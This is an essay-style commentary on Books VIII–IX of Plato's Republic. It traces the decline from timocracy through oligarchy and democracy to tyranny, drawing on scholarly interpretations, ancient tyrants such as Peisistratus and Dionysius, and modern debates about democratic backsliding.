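Socrates identifies timocracy with the constitution of Sparta and Crete, which he says most people praise (544c). Sparta's full citizens, the Spartiates, trained for war and ate in common messes. They lived off land worked by serfs called helots and also ruled the perioeci ("dwellers around"), who had their own towns but no political rights at Sparta. Admirers credited the system to a legendary lawgiver, Lycurgus.

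Menn shows that praise of the Spartan constitution was an established genre well before the *Republic*. The best surviving example is by Xenophon, another follower of Socrates, and Menn dates it to the 390s BC. Xenophon's Sparta has a good deal in common with Kallipolis. Both bar their elite from trade and regulate its breeding, including the ages of the parents. They also take children's education away from the parents, forbid private gold and silver, and even encourage young men to have fist fights to keep fit.

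Menn concludes from such parallels that Plato designed Kallipolis by correcting an idealised Sparta. Scholars have long argued over whether Plato basically admired Sparta, as Karl Popper held, or drew his ideal from a different source. Menn prefers to ask what Plato kept and what he changed. He finds the answer in Book VIII, where timocracy inherits from Kallipolis the features that Plato took from Sparta and approved of. Plato had removed the features that appear only after the fall, such as private estates, serfs, war for its own sake and leaders without philosophy.

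This reading explains why the first step down leads to Sparta. If Kallipolis is Sparta with philosophy and music added and private property removed, rulers who neglect the additions and bring back private property will end up with something like Sparta. A weakness of the reading is that Socrates does not present his city this way while he is building it. Menn acknowledges that Plato does not discuss Sparta explicitly until Book VIII, but points out that he works openly from Spartan and Cretan laws in the *Laws*.

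Plato also differs from Xenophon about why Sparta went wrong. Xenophon complains that the Spartans of his day have abandoned the laws of Lycurgus. They were once afraid to be caught with gold, he says, and now some boast of having it. He does not explain the change, and he finds no fault with the laws. Plato traces the decline to the original education, which never taught the Spartans to want the right things. Menn notices that Xenophon's own words support this diagnosis, because he says the old Spartans feared being caught with gold, not that they had no desire for it.

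Aristotle made a related criticism, which Menn quotes. Writers on Sparta praised its lawgiver for training the citizens to conquer and rule their neighbours. But a citizen who learns that it is good to rule others will try to rule his own city if he can, and the Spartans accused their leader Pausanias of this. According to Aristotle, Sparta's rule over the helots went so far that its chief magistrates formally declared war on them every year to let citizens kill them lawfully.

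### The good father's son

Socrates then turns from the city to the person who resembles it. Adeimantus says this man is rather like Glaucon, at least in competitiveness. Menn thinks that Plato had readers like Glaucon in mind, young Athenians who disliked their democracy and might admire Sparta. Socrates accepts the comparison but says that the timocratic man is more stubborn and less cultured. He enjoys music and speeches but cannot make a speech. He is harsh to slaves, gentle to free people and very obedient to officials, and he loves office, exercise and hunting (548d–549a).

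The timocratic man comes from a good home. His father lives in a badly governed city and avoids honours, offices and lawsuits, even when this puts him at a disadvantage. His mother complains to the boy that other women look down on her because her husband holds no office. She says her husband does not care about money, will not fight for his rights and is unmanly. The slaves privately urge the boy to pursue his father's debtors when he grows up. In the city he hears people call those who mind their own business simpletons, although Socrates defined justice in Book IV as minding one's own business.

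The father "waters" the reasoning part of his son's soul, while everyone else feeds appetite and spirit. Pulled both ways, the young man settles in the middle and lets spirit, which loves honour and victory, rule him (550b).

It is puzzling that the son hands himself over, if a soul consists only of reason, spirit and appetite. Johnstone (2011), in *Changing Rulers in the Soul*, argues that he does not choose to. Instead, the parts of his soul struggle for control, and their relative strength and alliances settle the outcome. Terence Irwin, the leading defender of the view that the son does choose, attributes the choice to reason. The son sees that his father's life does not do justice to every part of the soul, and decides that a life of honour offers more. Johnstone objects that reason would then keep the power to change the soul's government at any time, even in the most corrupt person,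 which the text does not support. He adds that no single authority in the city approves each change of regime, so a person who chooses would have no counterpart there.

The parallel with the city favours Johnstone. Plato uses nearly the same Greek phrase, "to the middle", for the rulers' compromise and for the son's, and none of the rulers had wanted the regime they ended up with. If Johnstone is right, the father could not have saved his son just by arguing better, because the boy hears other voices every day. Fossati adds that the father is a weak ally of reason. He has good values but, unlike a philosopher in Kallipolis, does not use them to govern, and his low standing makes his example less attractive to his son.

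Socrates says the son is not bad by nature but has fallen into bad company, so a good man can fail to produce a worthy successor even when nobody has got the marriage number wrong. In Kallipolis, the common nursery and supervised education would have kept such company away from the boy. A private household in a badly run city cannot do this, and dividing up the houses gave every ruler in the timocracy a private household.

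Fossati argues that timocracy is unstable because it lacks unity at three levels. The regime combines features of Kallipolis and oligarchy with some of its own. Separate households give the rulers separate things to care about, whereas they once all said "mine" of the same people and property. The household in which the timocratic man grows up is also divided. Francesca Calabi attributes the instability to spirit, which can side with either reason or appetite. Fossati accepts that spirit can do this but replies that the later regimes also suffer from conflicts of values, even though spirit does not rule them.

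The timocratic man's attitude to money changes even after his character has formed. He despises it when he is young but loves it more and more as he gets older (549a–b). Fossati (*Plato Journal*, 2024) traces this change to the man's upbringing. As a small child he watched his father shrug off debts, and later he listened to years of complaints about the losses. As an adult he is not allowed to get rich openly, which makes him cling more tightly to whatever he has hidden. Socrates himself says the change happens because the man lacks reason "blended with culture", the only thing that preserves a person's virtue throughout life.

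## From timocracy to oligarchy and democracy

In Plato's account, the money that timocratic rulers hide at home destroys their regime (550d). They invent ways to spend it and bend the laws to allow this, and soon neither they nor their wives obey the old rules. Each man sees what the others have and tries to match it, until most of the ruling class lives this way.

McAleer points out that the Greek word for these men's rivalry, *zêlos*, is the root of both "zealous" and "jealous", and that their old contest for honour now centres on wealth. Socrates explains the change by a general rule that people practise whatever they honour at the time and neglect what they don't (551a). He pictures wealth and virtue in the two pans of a balance, where one rises only as the other sinks. A man who lives for honour depends on other people's opinion of what deserves it, so he has good reason to seek wealth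 once his neighbours admire the rich.

In time the citizens put rich men in office and despise the poor. A law then bars anyone who owns less than a set sum from holding office, with a larger sum in stricter oligarchies. The rich push the law through by armed force or frighten the others into accepting it. Plato defines oligarchy by this property requirement, although the word means "rule by the few".

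### What is wrong with rule by the rich

Socrates first objects to the property qualification for office. If shipowners chose pilots by their wealth and turned away a poor man who steered better, the voyage would go badly, and a city is harder to govern than a ship (551c). He does not mention that the qualification is easy to apply, since anyone can count a man's property, whereas the rulers of Kallipolis had to judge a quality that nobody can see. But property does not show whether a man can rule well, and he can leave it to his son whatever the son is like.

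An oligarchy is also two cities, one of the rich and one of the poor, living in the same place and constantly plotting against each other. Aristotle called this absurd in the *Politics*, and asked why it should be truer of an oligarchy than of Sparta or any other city where some people own more than others (1316b). The question is awkward for Plato because the rulers of his timocracy have already made the farmers serfs. He could answer that timocracy separates masters from serfs, while oligarchy sets free citizens against one another, and a rich man can become one of the poor just by losing his money.

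An oligarchy fights badly because its rulers must either arm the poor, whom they fear more than the enemy, or fight alone in small numbers. They also hate to pay for a war. The same people farm, do business and serve as soldiers, which breaks the founding rule of Kallipolis that each person should do one job.

Socrates criticizes oligarchy most harshly for being the first regime to let a man sell everything he owns and go on living in the city without belonging to any part of it, whether as a trader, craftsman, cavalryman or foot soldier (552a). In the *Laws*, by contrast, Plato forbids a household to sell its allotment of land.

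Socrates calls the ruined man a drone, after the bees that eat honey and gather none. He was a drone even when he was rich, because he seemed to belong to the ruling class but only consumed. Winged drones have no stings, Socrates says, but God has given stings to some of the human ones. The stingless ones end up as beggars and the others as thieves, cutpurses and temple robbers. Oligarchies are full of both kinds, and their rulers hold the criminals down by force. Socrates blames poor education, bad upbringing and the way the city is organised for their presence.

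### A general's son turns to money

The person who resembles this city is the son of an honour-loving man. At first he imitates his father, but then he sees him crash against the city like a ship on a reef (553a–b). The father has been a general or held some other high office, and informers drag him into court. The court executes him, exiles him, or takes away his citizen rights and all his property.

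The son, now poor and frightened, throws the love of honour off the throne in his soul and slowly builds up money through thrift and hard work. Appetite takes the throne, dressed like a Persian king, and reason and spirit crouch beside it as slaves. Reason may calculate only how to turn a little money into more, and spirit may admire only riches and the rich. Adeimantus agrees that nothing else turns an ambitious young man into a greedy one so quickly or surely.

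The father's trial seems to fit Athens better than a timocracy, since Athenians often complained of informers who prosecuted for profit. Plato's characters need not live in the regimes they resemble. Johnstone (2013) makes this point in *Anarchic Souls* about the democratic man, who is so called because his soul is structured like a democracy. Plato does not present him as the typical democratic citizen.

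Most people consider the new money-maker respectable. He spends only on what he needs and holds down his other appetites by force, as the oligarchic city does with its criminals. But he restrains them because he fears for his property, not because he has persuaded himself that they are bad (554d). Socrates says his dishonesty shows when he can cheat safely, for instance as the guardian of an orphan. He is divided within himself, although his better desires usually win. He also competes poorly for public honours because he commits only a small part of his resources, so he loses but stays rich.

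Hitz, in *Degenerate Regimes in Plato's Republic*, calls qualities like his "shadow-virtues", weak versions of virtue that depend on appearances and have to be maintained by force. McAleer's example is Cephalus, the rich old man of Book I, whom Socrates treats with respect. Cephalus admits that he owes his honesty partly to his money, which has spared him the temptation to cheat.

### How lenders make revolutionaries

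Oligarchic rulers owe their position to wealth, so they do not want a law to stop young men from wasting their inheritances. They lend to these young men on the security of their property, then buy up the property and become richer and more respected still (555c). Some of their victims are men of ability, whom Socrates compares to drones with stings. They sit idle in the city, in debt or stripped of their rights or both, and long for a revolution. The lenders pretend not to see them and keep lending to anyone who does not resist. The Greek word *tokos* means both "offspring" and "interest", so Socrates can describe the loans as parents of a large family. As the interest grows, so does the number of drones and beggars in the city.

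Socrates names two laws that would stop lenders from ruining citizens in an oligarchy. One would forbid people to do as they like with their own property. The second-best law would make lenders bear the risk of most voluntary contracts (556a–b), so they could not sue to recover bad loans. Plato adopted a rule of this kind in the *Laws*.

Some invented figures show how the second law would work. A young man with land worth 300 borrows 100 for a year at 12% interest. If he repays, the lender makes 12. If he defaults and the lender takes the land in settlement, the lender makes 200, so lenders gain by seeking out borrowers who will default. Under the proposed law, the lender would lose the whole 100 if the borrower defaulted. Lending at 12% would then be profitable only if the chance of default were below about 11% (12 ÷ 112), so lenders would want borrowers with sober habits. Socrates claims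 only that such a law would make the pursuit of money less shameless and reduce the harm. The oligarchs pass neither law because they profit from the practice.

The rulers also neglect their own children, who grow up idle and too soft to resist pleasure or pain. Then rich and poor meet on a march, at a festival, aboard a ship or in battle. In Shorey's translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, a "lean, sinewy, sunburnt pauper" stands next to a rich man "bred in the shade", who is fat, panting and helpless (556d). The poor man concludes that such people keep their wealth only because the poor are cowards, and the poor begin to say so to one another in private. The rulers now face the danger that Socrates saw in arming the poor.

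A city in this state is like an unhealthy body, which needs only a slight push to fall ill. Civil war may break out when one party calls in allies from an oligarchic city or the other from a democratic one, and sometimes it breaks out without outside involvement. Like oligarchy, democracy is established by force of arms or by fear. The victorious poor kill some of their opponents, exile others, and give everyone who remains an equal share in citizenship and office, filling most offices by lot (557a).

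According to Pomona College's *Degeneration of the just city*, each defective city causes some of its members to bring it down, and the next city reflects their character. The change from oligarchy to democracy fits this pattern only in part, because lean, hardened men win the fighting but the new city resembles the ruined spendthrifts.

### A city that stops testing its rulers

The democratic city is full of freedom and free speech, and everyone arranges his life as he pleases. Socrates compares it to a many-coloured cloak and says that many people would judge it the most beautiful regime of all. It contains every type of character, and so every type of constitution. Anyone who wants to found a city should go there and choose a model, as if in a "bazaar of constitutions" (557d). Nobody has to hold office, even if he is qualified, and nobody has to obey, or fight when the others are at war.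 Men under sentence of death or exile stroll about like ghosts, and nobody takes any notice.

One item in this list bears directly on succession. Socrates and his friends had laid down that only people with extraordinary gifts could become good without playing and working among fine things from childhood. Socrates says that democracy tramples on this principle (558b). Its citizens do not care what a man did before entering politics, and they honour him if he only says that he loves the people. Timocrats chose rulers for their record in war and oligarchs for their property, which are poor tests, but democratic citizens apply no test and give equality to "equals and unequals alike".

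### Necessary and unnecessary desires

To describe the person who matches this city, Socrates first divides desires into necessary and unnecessary ones. A desire is necessary if we cannot get rid of it or if satisfying it does us good (558d–e). It is unnecessary if training from childhood could remove it and it does us no good, or even harms us. Every desire is one or the other, because the second definition negates the first.

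Socrates counts the desire for bread as necessary both because bread keeps us healthy and because we die without it. The desire for something tasty to eat with the bread is also necessary, as far as it helps to keep us fit. A craving for more elaborate food is unnecessary, and Socrates applies the same test to sex and the other appetites. He also calls the necessary desires money-making, because they help people to produce things, and the unnecessary ones spendthrift. The oligarchic man lives by his necessary desires, while the drone lives by his unnecessary ones.

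McAleer thinks "necessary" is an awkward word for the desire for tasty food, since people can learn to do without it. He prefers the scheme of Epicurus, a philosopher born a few years after Plato's death, who distinguished necessary desires from natural ones. For Epicurus, a desire is necessary only if leaving it unsatisfied causes physical pain. Wanting a favourite dish is natural but unnecessary. If a man is still furious hours after finding the restaurant shut, his desire isn't even natural, and the fault is in him. Plato could accept this correction without much loss, because his argument needs only some line between desires that deserve to be satisfied and desires that do not, and the democratic man refuses to draw one.

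### The thrifty father's son

The oligarchic man brings his son up to be as stingy as himself. Then the young man falls in with the drones, wild and cunning people who can supply every kind of pleasure, and tastes their honey. The opposing desires in his soul now get help from outside, as the parties in the city did. His new friends strengthen his unnecessary desires, while his father and other relatives support the thrifty ones by scolding him.

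Sometimes thrift wins and the young man's sense of shame returns. But new desires, like the ones he has banished, grow unnoticed because his father knows nothing about true education (560a–b). They eventually seize the citadel of his soul, which lacks the studies and true beliefs that should have guarded it.

Under the influence of false beliefs, the young man learns to call reverence foolishness, self-control unmanly, and moderation boorish. He also learns to call insolence good breeding and shamelessness courage. Saxonhouse (1998), in *Democracy, Equality, and Eide*, follows James Adam in hearing an echo of the historian Thucydides' account of how words changed their meanings during the civil war on Corcyra.

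If the young man is lucky, he calms down with age and lets some of the exiled desires back in. He then treats all pleasures as equal, and rejects any suggestion that some come from good desires and others from bad ones. He lets each pleasure rule him until he has had enough of it, as if it had been chosen for office by lot, and then turns to the next. One day he drinks wine and listens to the flute, and another day he drinks water and diets. He exercises, idles and dabbles in philosophy. He jumps up in political meetings and says whatever occurs to him. He envies soldiers for a while and then businessmen. He calls this life free and happy, and keeps to it until he dies.

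Commentators disagree about what rules the democratic man. McAleer gives the usual answer, that unnecessary appetites do. Johnstone argues that no part of the soul rules him for long. A man ruled by unnecessary appetites would organise his life around luxury, but this one diets and takes up military training. Unlike the philosopher, the timocrat and the oligarch, he has no overriding aim. The Greek word for his desires, *epithumia*, doesn't settle the question, because Socrates also uses it for the desires of reason and spirit (580d). Scott, one of Johnstone's opponents, suggests that this man wants victory or discovery in the way that other people want a drink, but Johnstone finds no support for that in the text.

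Johnstone's reading suits the comparison with the lot, since a lottery that only one class could win would hardly be democratic. But if reason sometimes gets a turn to rule, it is harder to explain why the democratic man ranks below the miser, whose reason is a slave. Presumably he ranks lower because his reason gets its turn by chance and holds it no longer than thirst does, while the miser at least controls his worst desires.

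### How each regime destroys itself

Socrates says that democracy falls for the same reason as oligarchy (562b). The oligarchs took wealth as their good and were ruined by their insatiable desire for it and their neglect of everything else. The desire for freedom will ruin democracy in the same way. The oligarchs' neglect matters as much as their greed, because the lenders were good at making money but paid no attention to their sons' characters, their debtors' anger or their own fitness for war.

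The rule does not cover every step. Kallipolis did not fall through too much wisdom, and timocracy fits only loosely, because its rulers gave up honour for money. Still, men who had spent their lives seeking admiration had no reason to refuse wealth once people began to admire it.

Freedom is also a peculiar thing to pursue without limit. McAleer observes that pursuing wealth at least imposes some discipline, whereas pursuing freedom leaves open what to want. Johnstone goes further and argues that the democratic man treats freedom as a ban on restraining any desire, not as a goal. If that is right, he cannot set a limit to freedom, since any limit would be a restraint.

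In these families, each father passes on a way of life without a reason for it that would still hold when circumstances change. The general's son follows his father's example until it ends in disaster. The miser restrains himself because he fears poverty, but his son grows up with money and without that fear, and nobody gives him another reason for restraint.

The general's son gives way to grief and fear, and the miser's son to pleasure and clever talk. The elders of Kallipolis tested every candidate against these dangers, but no one tests the sons in these households. Reasons alone may not be enough to protect a son, since the timocratic man's father did appeal to his son's reason, and everyone else's influence outweighed his.

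### How much of this was Athens?

Adam thought Plato drew this picture more from Athens than from any other city, and that despite its exaggeration it brings Athens closer to us than almost any other ancient work. Julia Annas thought the picture did not fit Athens. Legutko, in *Plato's Two Democracies*, quotes her view that Athens was a populist democracy about as tolerant of open nonconformity as America in the McCarthy years. He also quotes Leo Strauss, who complained that Plato writes as if democratic Athens had not executed Socrates. Strauss also cited the persecutions of 415 BC, when the Athenians punished guilty and innocent alike after someone mutilated the city's statues of Hermes.

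Some details in Plato's picture are accurate. The Athenians filled most offices by lot and were proud of their free speech. Shorey's notes to Plato collect passages from Isocrates, Demosthenes and other writers on the mildness of their democracy. Other details are false. The Athenians elected their generals, questioned the men chosen by lot before they took office, and conscripted citizens. Plato mentions juries only in passing (557e–558a), and Saxonhouse points out that the assembly, where citizens debated and voted, is missing from his description of the city. But she thinks Annas goes too far. An Athenian might be a juror, a voter, a soldier and a port inspector in turn, so Plato had some basis for his man who does a bit of everything.

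Legutko explains the mismatch by arguing that Book VIII describes two democracies. One is the anarchic city of many-coloured lives, which has no settled government. The other is a populist regime made up of rich men, working poor and drones, with the drones running its politics. This second regime resembles the democracies that other Greek writers describe. Legutko's reading would explain why Adam recognised Athens in Book VIII and Annas did not.

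Another possibility is that Plato was not trying to describe Athens. Cacoullos (2016), in *Democracy in Republic*, insists that Plato offers a model of a city, though he may have had Athens in mind. Enache (2023), in *The Principle of Decay*, derives all four bad regimes from the three parts of the state and the soul instead of from history. Marshall and Bilsborough (2010), in *The Republic's Ambiguous Democracy*, note that Plato's later dialogue the *Statesman* distinguishes lawful from lawless democracy. They suggest that the city in Book VIII may be closer to the lawless kind than the Athens that tried Socrates was.

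### Is the account as hostile as it looks?

Saxonhouse finds no word for "decline" in Book VIII. She calls the move from oligarchy to democracy "a blessing", because it leaves behind extreme poverty and the hatred between rich and poor. The new city is gentle and forces nobody into a role. She acknowledges the killings that begin it and the tyrant who ends it. She traces both the gentleness and the danger to the citizens' refusal to sort people into kinds, which leaves them no way to tell good from bad. Without such distinctions, the city could not carry out anything like the testing of the metals.

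The missing word matters little, since Socrates introduces the four regimes as forms of wickedness (449a). In Book IX he also asks Glaucon to rank all five characters by happiness, and Glaucon ranks them in both virtue and happiness in the order they appeared (580b). Sara Monoson objects that Socrates then confirms only the top and bottom places. Marshall and Bilsborough reply that Socrates had asked for the whole order.

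They see a better argument for democracy in what it offers philosophers. If everyone may live as he likes, philosophers may too, and they have a better chance of coming to know the good. Socrates says that someone who wants to design a city, "as we were just now doing", must probably go to a democracy. He says this in Piraeus, the port of democratic Athens, in a conversation that timocratic or oligarchic rulers might well have found subversive. He may be somewhat sarcastic, but he probably doesn't mean to deny that democracy offers this freedom.

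Book VI supports the case against democracy. There the crowd draws gifted young people away from philosophy and attacks anyone who wins one of them back with "private plots and public trials" (494e), which would have reminded Plato's readers of Socrates. But such gifted people are rare, so the danger may seldom arise. Socrates also thinks that ordinary people could come to accept philosophers as rulers (501c–502a), though he says so while discussing the best city. Marshall and Bilsborough conclude that the *Republic* does not settle how bad democracy is.

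They are probably right about the prospects of philosophers, but too cautious about the ranking. Glaucon ranks characters by their virtue and happiness, not regimes by how safely a philosopher could live in them. When Plato takes up a different question in the *Statesman*, he calls democracy the best of the lawless regimes, because it divides power among so many people that it can do no great good or harm (303a).

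Legutko goes further and suggests that democracy could be the starting point for a return to Kallipolis, because the philosophers of Book VI demand a clean slate and a city without fixed institutions comes closest to being one. This is hard to believe. The philosophers would clean the slate by sending everyone over the age of ten out of the city and raising the remaining children themselves (540e–541a). Democratic citizens, who don't go to war unless they feel like it, would hardly give up their children. Philosophers in a democracy are free to describe the best city, as Socrates does, but this doesn't put them in power, because the citizens still choose their officials by lot.

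## From democracy to tyranny

Politicians in a democracy can always win favour by offering more freedom. Socrates compares them to bad wine stewards who serve thirsty guests undiluted wine (562c–d). Once the citizens are drunk on freedom, if officials refuse to allow them more freedom, the citizens call those officials oligarchs.

The habit spreads from politics into private life. Fathers fear their sons, teachers flatter their pupils, and old men copy the young to avoid seeming disagreeable. Slaves are as free as the people who bought them. In Plato's comic exaggeration, even the donkeys walk straight into anyone who doesn't step aside (563c). The citizens become so touchy that they cannot bear any hint of a master, and in the end they ignore the laws, written and unwritten.

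### How the people get a master

Socrates divides the democratic city into three classes (564c–565a). The first is the drones, who are much fiercer than under an oligarchy, which kept them out of office, and who now run nearly everything. The boldest make the speeches, while the rest sit around the platform, buzz, and let nobody speak on the other side. The second class is the rich, who are mostly the thriftiest people in the city, and the drones feed on them. The third and largest class is the small farmers, who work their own land and keep out of politics. They have the most power when they meet in the assembly, but they seldom meet unless they get a share of the wealth the drones take from the rich.

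The drone leaders take property from the rich, give some to the people and keep most of it. When the rich defend themselves in the assembly, their opponents accuse them of plotting an oligarchy. The rich may have planned nothing of the kind, but when they see that slander has turned the people against them, they become oligarchs in earnest, "whether they wish it or not" (565c). Each side then takes the other to court.

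The people respond by making one man their protector, and Socrates says that every tyrant begins this way. He recalls a legend about a shrine of Zeus in Arcadia, where anyone who tasted the one piece of human flesh among the sacrificial meat turned into a wolf. Socrates compares this to the protector bringing a false charge against a citizen and having him killed. The protector also banishes others and hints that he will cancel debts and redistribute land. After this, his enemies will kill him unless he becomes their master (566a). If they drive him out, he returns as a complete tyrant. If they plot to murder him, he asks the people for a bodyguard, and the people agree because they fear for him and not for themselves.

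At first the new ruler smiles at everyone, denies that he is a tyrant and hands out land. Then he starts wars, so that the people will need a leader. The war taxes keep them poor and too busy to plot against him, and he can send independent-minded men to the front to die. The bravest of his old supporters begin to criticise him, so he has to remove them too.

To stay in power, the tyrant must notice who is brave, great-souled, wise or rich, and get rid of them all (567b–c). The elders of Kallipolis also watched for courage and wisdom, but to find the next rulers. Socrates remarks that the tyrant does the opposite of doctors, who remove the worst from a body and leave the best. After this purge, the city has few people left who could govern it well, even if the tyrant dies.

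Only foreign mercenaries and slaves he has freed will now protect the tyrant. He pays them from the temple treasuries and his victims' property, and then makes the people support them. When the people order him to leave, as a father might turn out a grown son with his drunken friends, they discover that he has taken away their weapons.

In *Plato's Theory of Democratic Decline*, Fissell (2011) notes that some passages seem to blame the leaders for this and others the people, and concludes that neither group is solely to blame. The story supports this conclusion, since the leaders' lies work because the people want a share of the money.

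### Does too much freedom cause servitude?

Socrates explains the result by a general rule that any excess tends to provoke a reaction towards its opposite, in the seasons, plants, animal bodies and above all constitutions. Too much freedom therefore probably turns into too much slavery, both for a city and for a person (563e–564a). McAleer compares the rule to Newton's third law of motion, which pairs every action with an equal and opposite reaction. The comparison is generous to Plato, because Newton's law is exact and has no exceptions, while Socrates gives no historical examples of his rule and keeps saying "probably". The rule also does not explain why freedom should give way to one man's tyranny rather than, say, harsh rule by the rich.

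Socrates then infers that tyranny probably develops from no regime except democracy. Shorey notes that the German scholar Otto Apelt treated this as a logical mistake. Even if extreme freedom always led to tyranny, some tyrannies could still start in other ways. Shorey considered Socrates' remark only a slight exaggeration. Apelt is right about the logic, but the account of how a democracy falls doesn't depend on the inference.

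That account contains a better argument than the general rule. Freedom lets the drones into office and wears away respect for laws and officials, so nobody has the authority to stop the protector when he begins to kill. This is plausible, but it shows only that an extremely free city has weak defences against a popular leader, not that freedom produces one.

The farmers are also hard to explain with the theory. They are quiet people who would rather be at work, and they come to the assembly for money, not for more freedom. A leader could bribe and frighten them in the same way in a city where sons still obeyed their fathers.

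### Two tyrants Plato knew of

Shorey refers readers to the fifth-century historian Herodotus for a parallel to the tyrant's request for a bodyguard. Herodotus tells the story of Peisistratus, who first seized Athens in about 561 BC. Two factions were already fighting over the city when Peisistratus formed a third. He wounded himself and his mules, drove into the marketplace and claimed that his enemies had tried to kill him. The Athenians voted him a guard of men with clubs, and he used them to take the Acropolis. His rivals drove him out twice. He came back the second time with money and mercenaries, and according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, he then tricked the citizens out of their weapons.

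Peisistratus's methods closely match those of Plato's tyrant, but he cannot have risen from an excess of democratic freedom, because Athens was not yet a democracy. Herodotus says that in his first period of rule he left the existing offices and laws alone and governed well. The *Constitution* reports that he lent money to poor farmers and kept the peace, partly so that they would stay on their land and have no time for politics. Plato's tyrant also keeps his subjects busy, but he does it by taxing them for wars.

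Dionysius I of Syracuse is a closer match for Plato's tyrant. He took power in 405 BC and was still ruling when Plato wrote the *Republic*. According to the historian Diodorus, he accused the city's generals of treason during a war with Carthage, won election as general himself, and soon held sole command. He staged an attack on his own camp to get a bodyguard. Later he gave houses and land to his mercenaries, enrolled freed slaves as "new citizens", and had the citizens' weapons seized while their owners were out harvesting. Plato also calls the tyrant's freed slaves "new citizens" (568a).

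Syracuse was a democracy when this began, which fits Plato's theory. But Carthage had already destroyed several Greek cities in Sicily, so fear of a real enemy caused much of what Socrates attributes to quarrels over money. Diodorus also wrote more than three centuries later, and by then Plato's portrait of the tyrant may have influenced how people told such stories.

Asking for a bodyguard was a familiar trick of would-be tyrants. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle illustrates reasoning from examples with the argument that Dionysius must be aiming at tyranny because he wants a guard, as Peisistratus did before him. In the *Politics* he agrees with Plato that most tyrants had started as popular leaders, but says that this seldom happened any more (1305a). In earlier times the same man had led both the people and the army, but by Aristotle's day popular leaders were trained speakers who knew little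 about war.

### Plato's account and democracies today

Several recent scholars have used this passage to explain how democracies break down. Hobbs, in *Why Plato Matters Now*, acknowledges that Plato was writing about a democracy in which citizens voted directly on laws, but still finds his sequence a useful warning. She points to the cult around the leader, his use of the courts against his enemies, and his habit of calling every opponent a hater of the people.

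Plato's protector has no armed force until he persuades the people to give him one, while a modern president usually commands the army and police from the first day in office. This difference matters more than she allows, because a president who commands the army brings back the combination of popular leader and general that Aristotle thought had disappeared.

Ballacci (2025), in *Ancient Demagoguery and Contemporary Populism*, compares ancient ideas about demagogues with current theories of populism and finds that Aristotle adds to Plato's account. Plato tends to treat democracy itself as the problem, whereas Aristotle ties demagogues to its worst form, in which the assembly overrides the laws by decree. Aristotle also says the danger grows as the middle class shrinks and the gap between rich and poor widens. His account is easier to test because it predicts which democracies should be safe.

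The overall figures show a slow decline in democracy. *Global Challenges to Democracy* reports that Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, recorded eighteen consecutive years of global decline. V-Dem, a research project based on surveys of experts, counted 100 countries that met its minimum standard for democracy in 2011 and 91 in 2023. These totals do not explain why democracy declined in any particular country.

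Venezuela followed Plato's steps unusually closely. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 as the champion of the poor, spent oil money on them and attacked his opponents as oligarchs. In April 2002 some of those opponents behaved like oligarchs. The head of the main business federation took power with the help of army officers and dissolved the national assembly and the supreme court. He held power for less than two days. Chávez then returned and later filled the supreme court with his supporters. The case fits Plato's point that false or exaggerated accusations can create the enemy they describe.

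Other cases count against Plato's account. Soldiers overthrew elected governments in Myanmar in 2021 and in Niger in 2023 without first becoming protectors of the people. Countries with very extensive civil liberties, such as Norway and New Zealand, have remained stable, although the rule about excess suggests they should be among the first to fall. A defender of Plato could reply that he meant contempt for law, and that Norwegians obey theirs. That reading would make the rule consistent with Norway's stability, but it also means that a country can have a great deal of freedom without the danger he describes.

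Some writers have applied the passage to Donald Trump. In 2016 the journalist Andrew Sullivan argued that the United States was close to tyranny because it was too democratic. An interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books (LARB, 2016) contrasted his view with that of Roslyn Fuller, who thinks the country is not democratic enough and should have copied Athens instead of Rome. *Navigating Democracy's Fragile Boundary* argues only that Trump's style resembles that of Plato's tyrant, and concedes that the case for calling him a tyrant is weaker on his actions and policies.

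Public Seminar's *Democracy and Tyranny in the City and the Soul* (2017) objected that Sullivan had neglected half of Plato's theory, the connection between a regime and the souls of its citizens. It argued that a would-be tyrant needs a public whose character suits tyranny, and that Americans did not yet have that character. Plato gives more space to the tyrant's own character than most modern writers who apply his theory.

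### The man with one ruling passion

To explain this character, Socrates divides the unnecessary desires again, setting apart the lawless ones, which probably everyone has (571b). They come out in dreams, when reason is asleep and the "beastly and savage part" of the soul is full of food and wine. In a dream a man may sleep with his mother, commit murder or eat forbidden food. A sensible person can quiet these desires by going to bed neither hungry nor stuffed, with his anger settled and his mind on something worth thinking about. Shorey notes that followers of Freud later discovered that Plato had anticipated their main idea.

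The tyrannical man is the son of the democratic man, who gave every desire its turn and thought this moderate. Bad company and his family again pull the son in opposite directions. When his corrupters see that they may lose him, they plant a single overwhelming passion in him, which Socrates calls *erôs*, or love, and describes as a great winged drone (572e–573a). Shorey thinks Plato's word for these corrupters, "magi", alludes to the Persian priests who put an impostor on the throne.

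Socrates describes the young man's soul falling as the city did. A passion becomes the protector of his idle desires, takes madness as its bodyguard, and kills or drives out any belief or desire that still feels shame. He spends his income, borrows, and runs through his property. He steals from his parents and beats them if they resist, then turns to burglary and robbing temples, doing awake what he once did only in dreams.

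McAleer traces the whole decline through what restrains such desires in each type of man. Reason restrains them in the philosopher, shame in the timocrat and fear in the oligarch. The democratic man wavers between shame and fear, and nothing restrains the tyrannical man.

When a city contains only a few men like this, they become petty criminals or hire themselves out to a foreign tyrant. When there are many, they and their foolish followers make a tyrant of whichever man has the most tyrannical soul (575c–d), whereas the ideal city chose its rulers from its best guardians.

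McAleer objects that Plato's frenzied tyrant doesn't resemble Hitler or Stalin, who were hardly out of control with lust. The character also fits badly with the *Republic*'s opening challenge, which calls for an unjust man clever enough to seem perfectly just. The objection is good, and Book VIII strengthens it, because the politician there times his smiles, wars and purges carefully. Someone could pursue a single passion methodically, but Socrates compares the frenzied tyrant to a drunkard and a lunatic. Plato seems to have combined a shrewd account of how tyrants take power with a portrait of an addict.

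### Why the tyrant is the unhappiest man

Glaucon's original question was whether injustice pays, and Socrates now gives three arguments that it does not. The first relies on the city–soul analogy. A city under a tyrant is enslaved, poor and frightened, so a soul ruled by a tyrannical passion must be too. Such a man is worse off if he gains real power. Socrates imagines a god carrying off a man with fifty slaves to a desert where no free neighbours can help him (578e). The owner would have to flatter his own slaves to stay alive. The tyrant lives like this all the time, and cannot travel abroad to see the sights.

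The second argument compares pleasures. Lovers of wisdom, honour and money each call their own life the most pleasant. To judge between them, Socrates chooses the philosopher, who has known the other pleasures since childhood, while the money-lover may never have experienced the pleasure of learning (582a–d). This argument is less decisive than Glaucon thinks. Making a little money does not teach a philosopher what it is like to love money above everything, so he too may be a poor judge of a life he hasn't lived.

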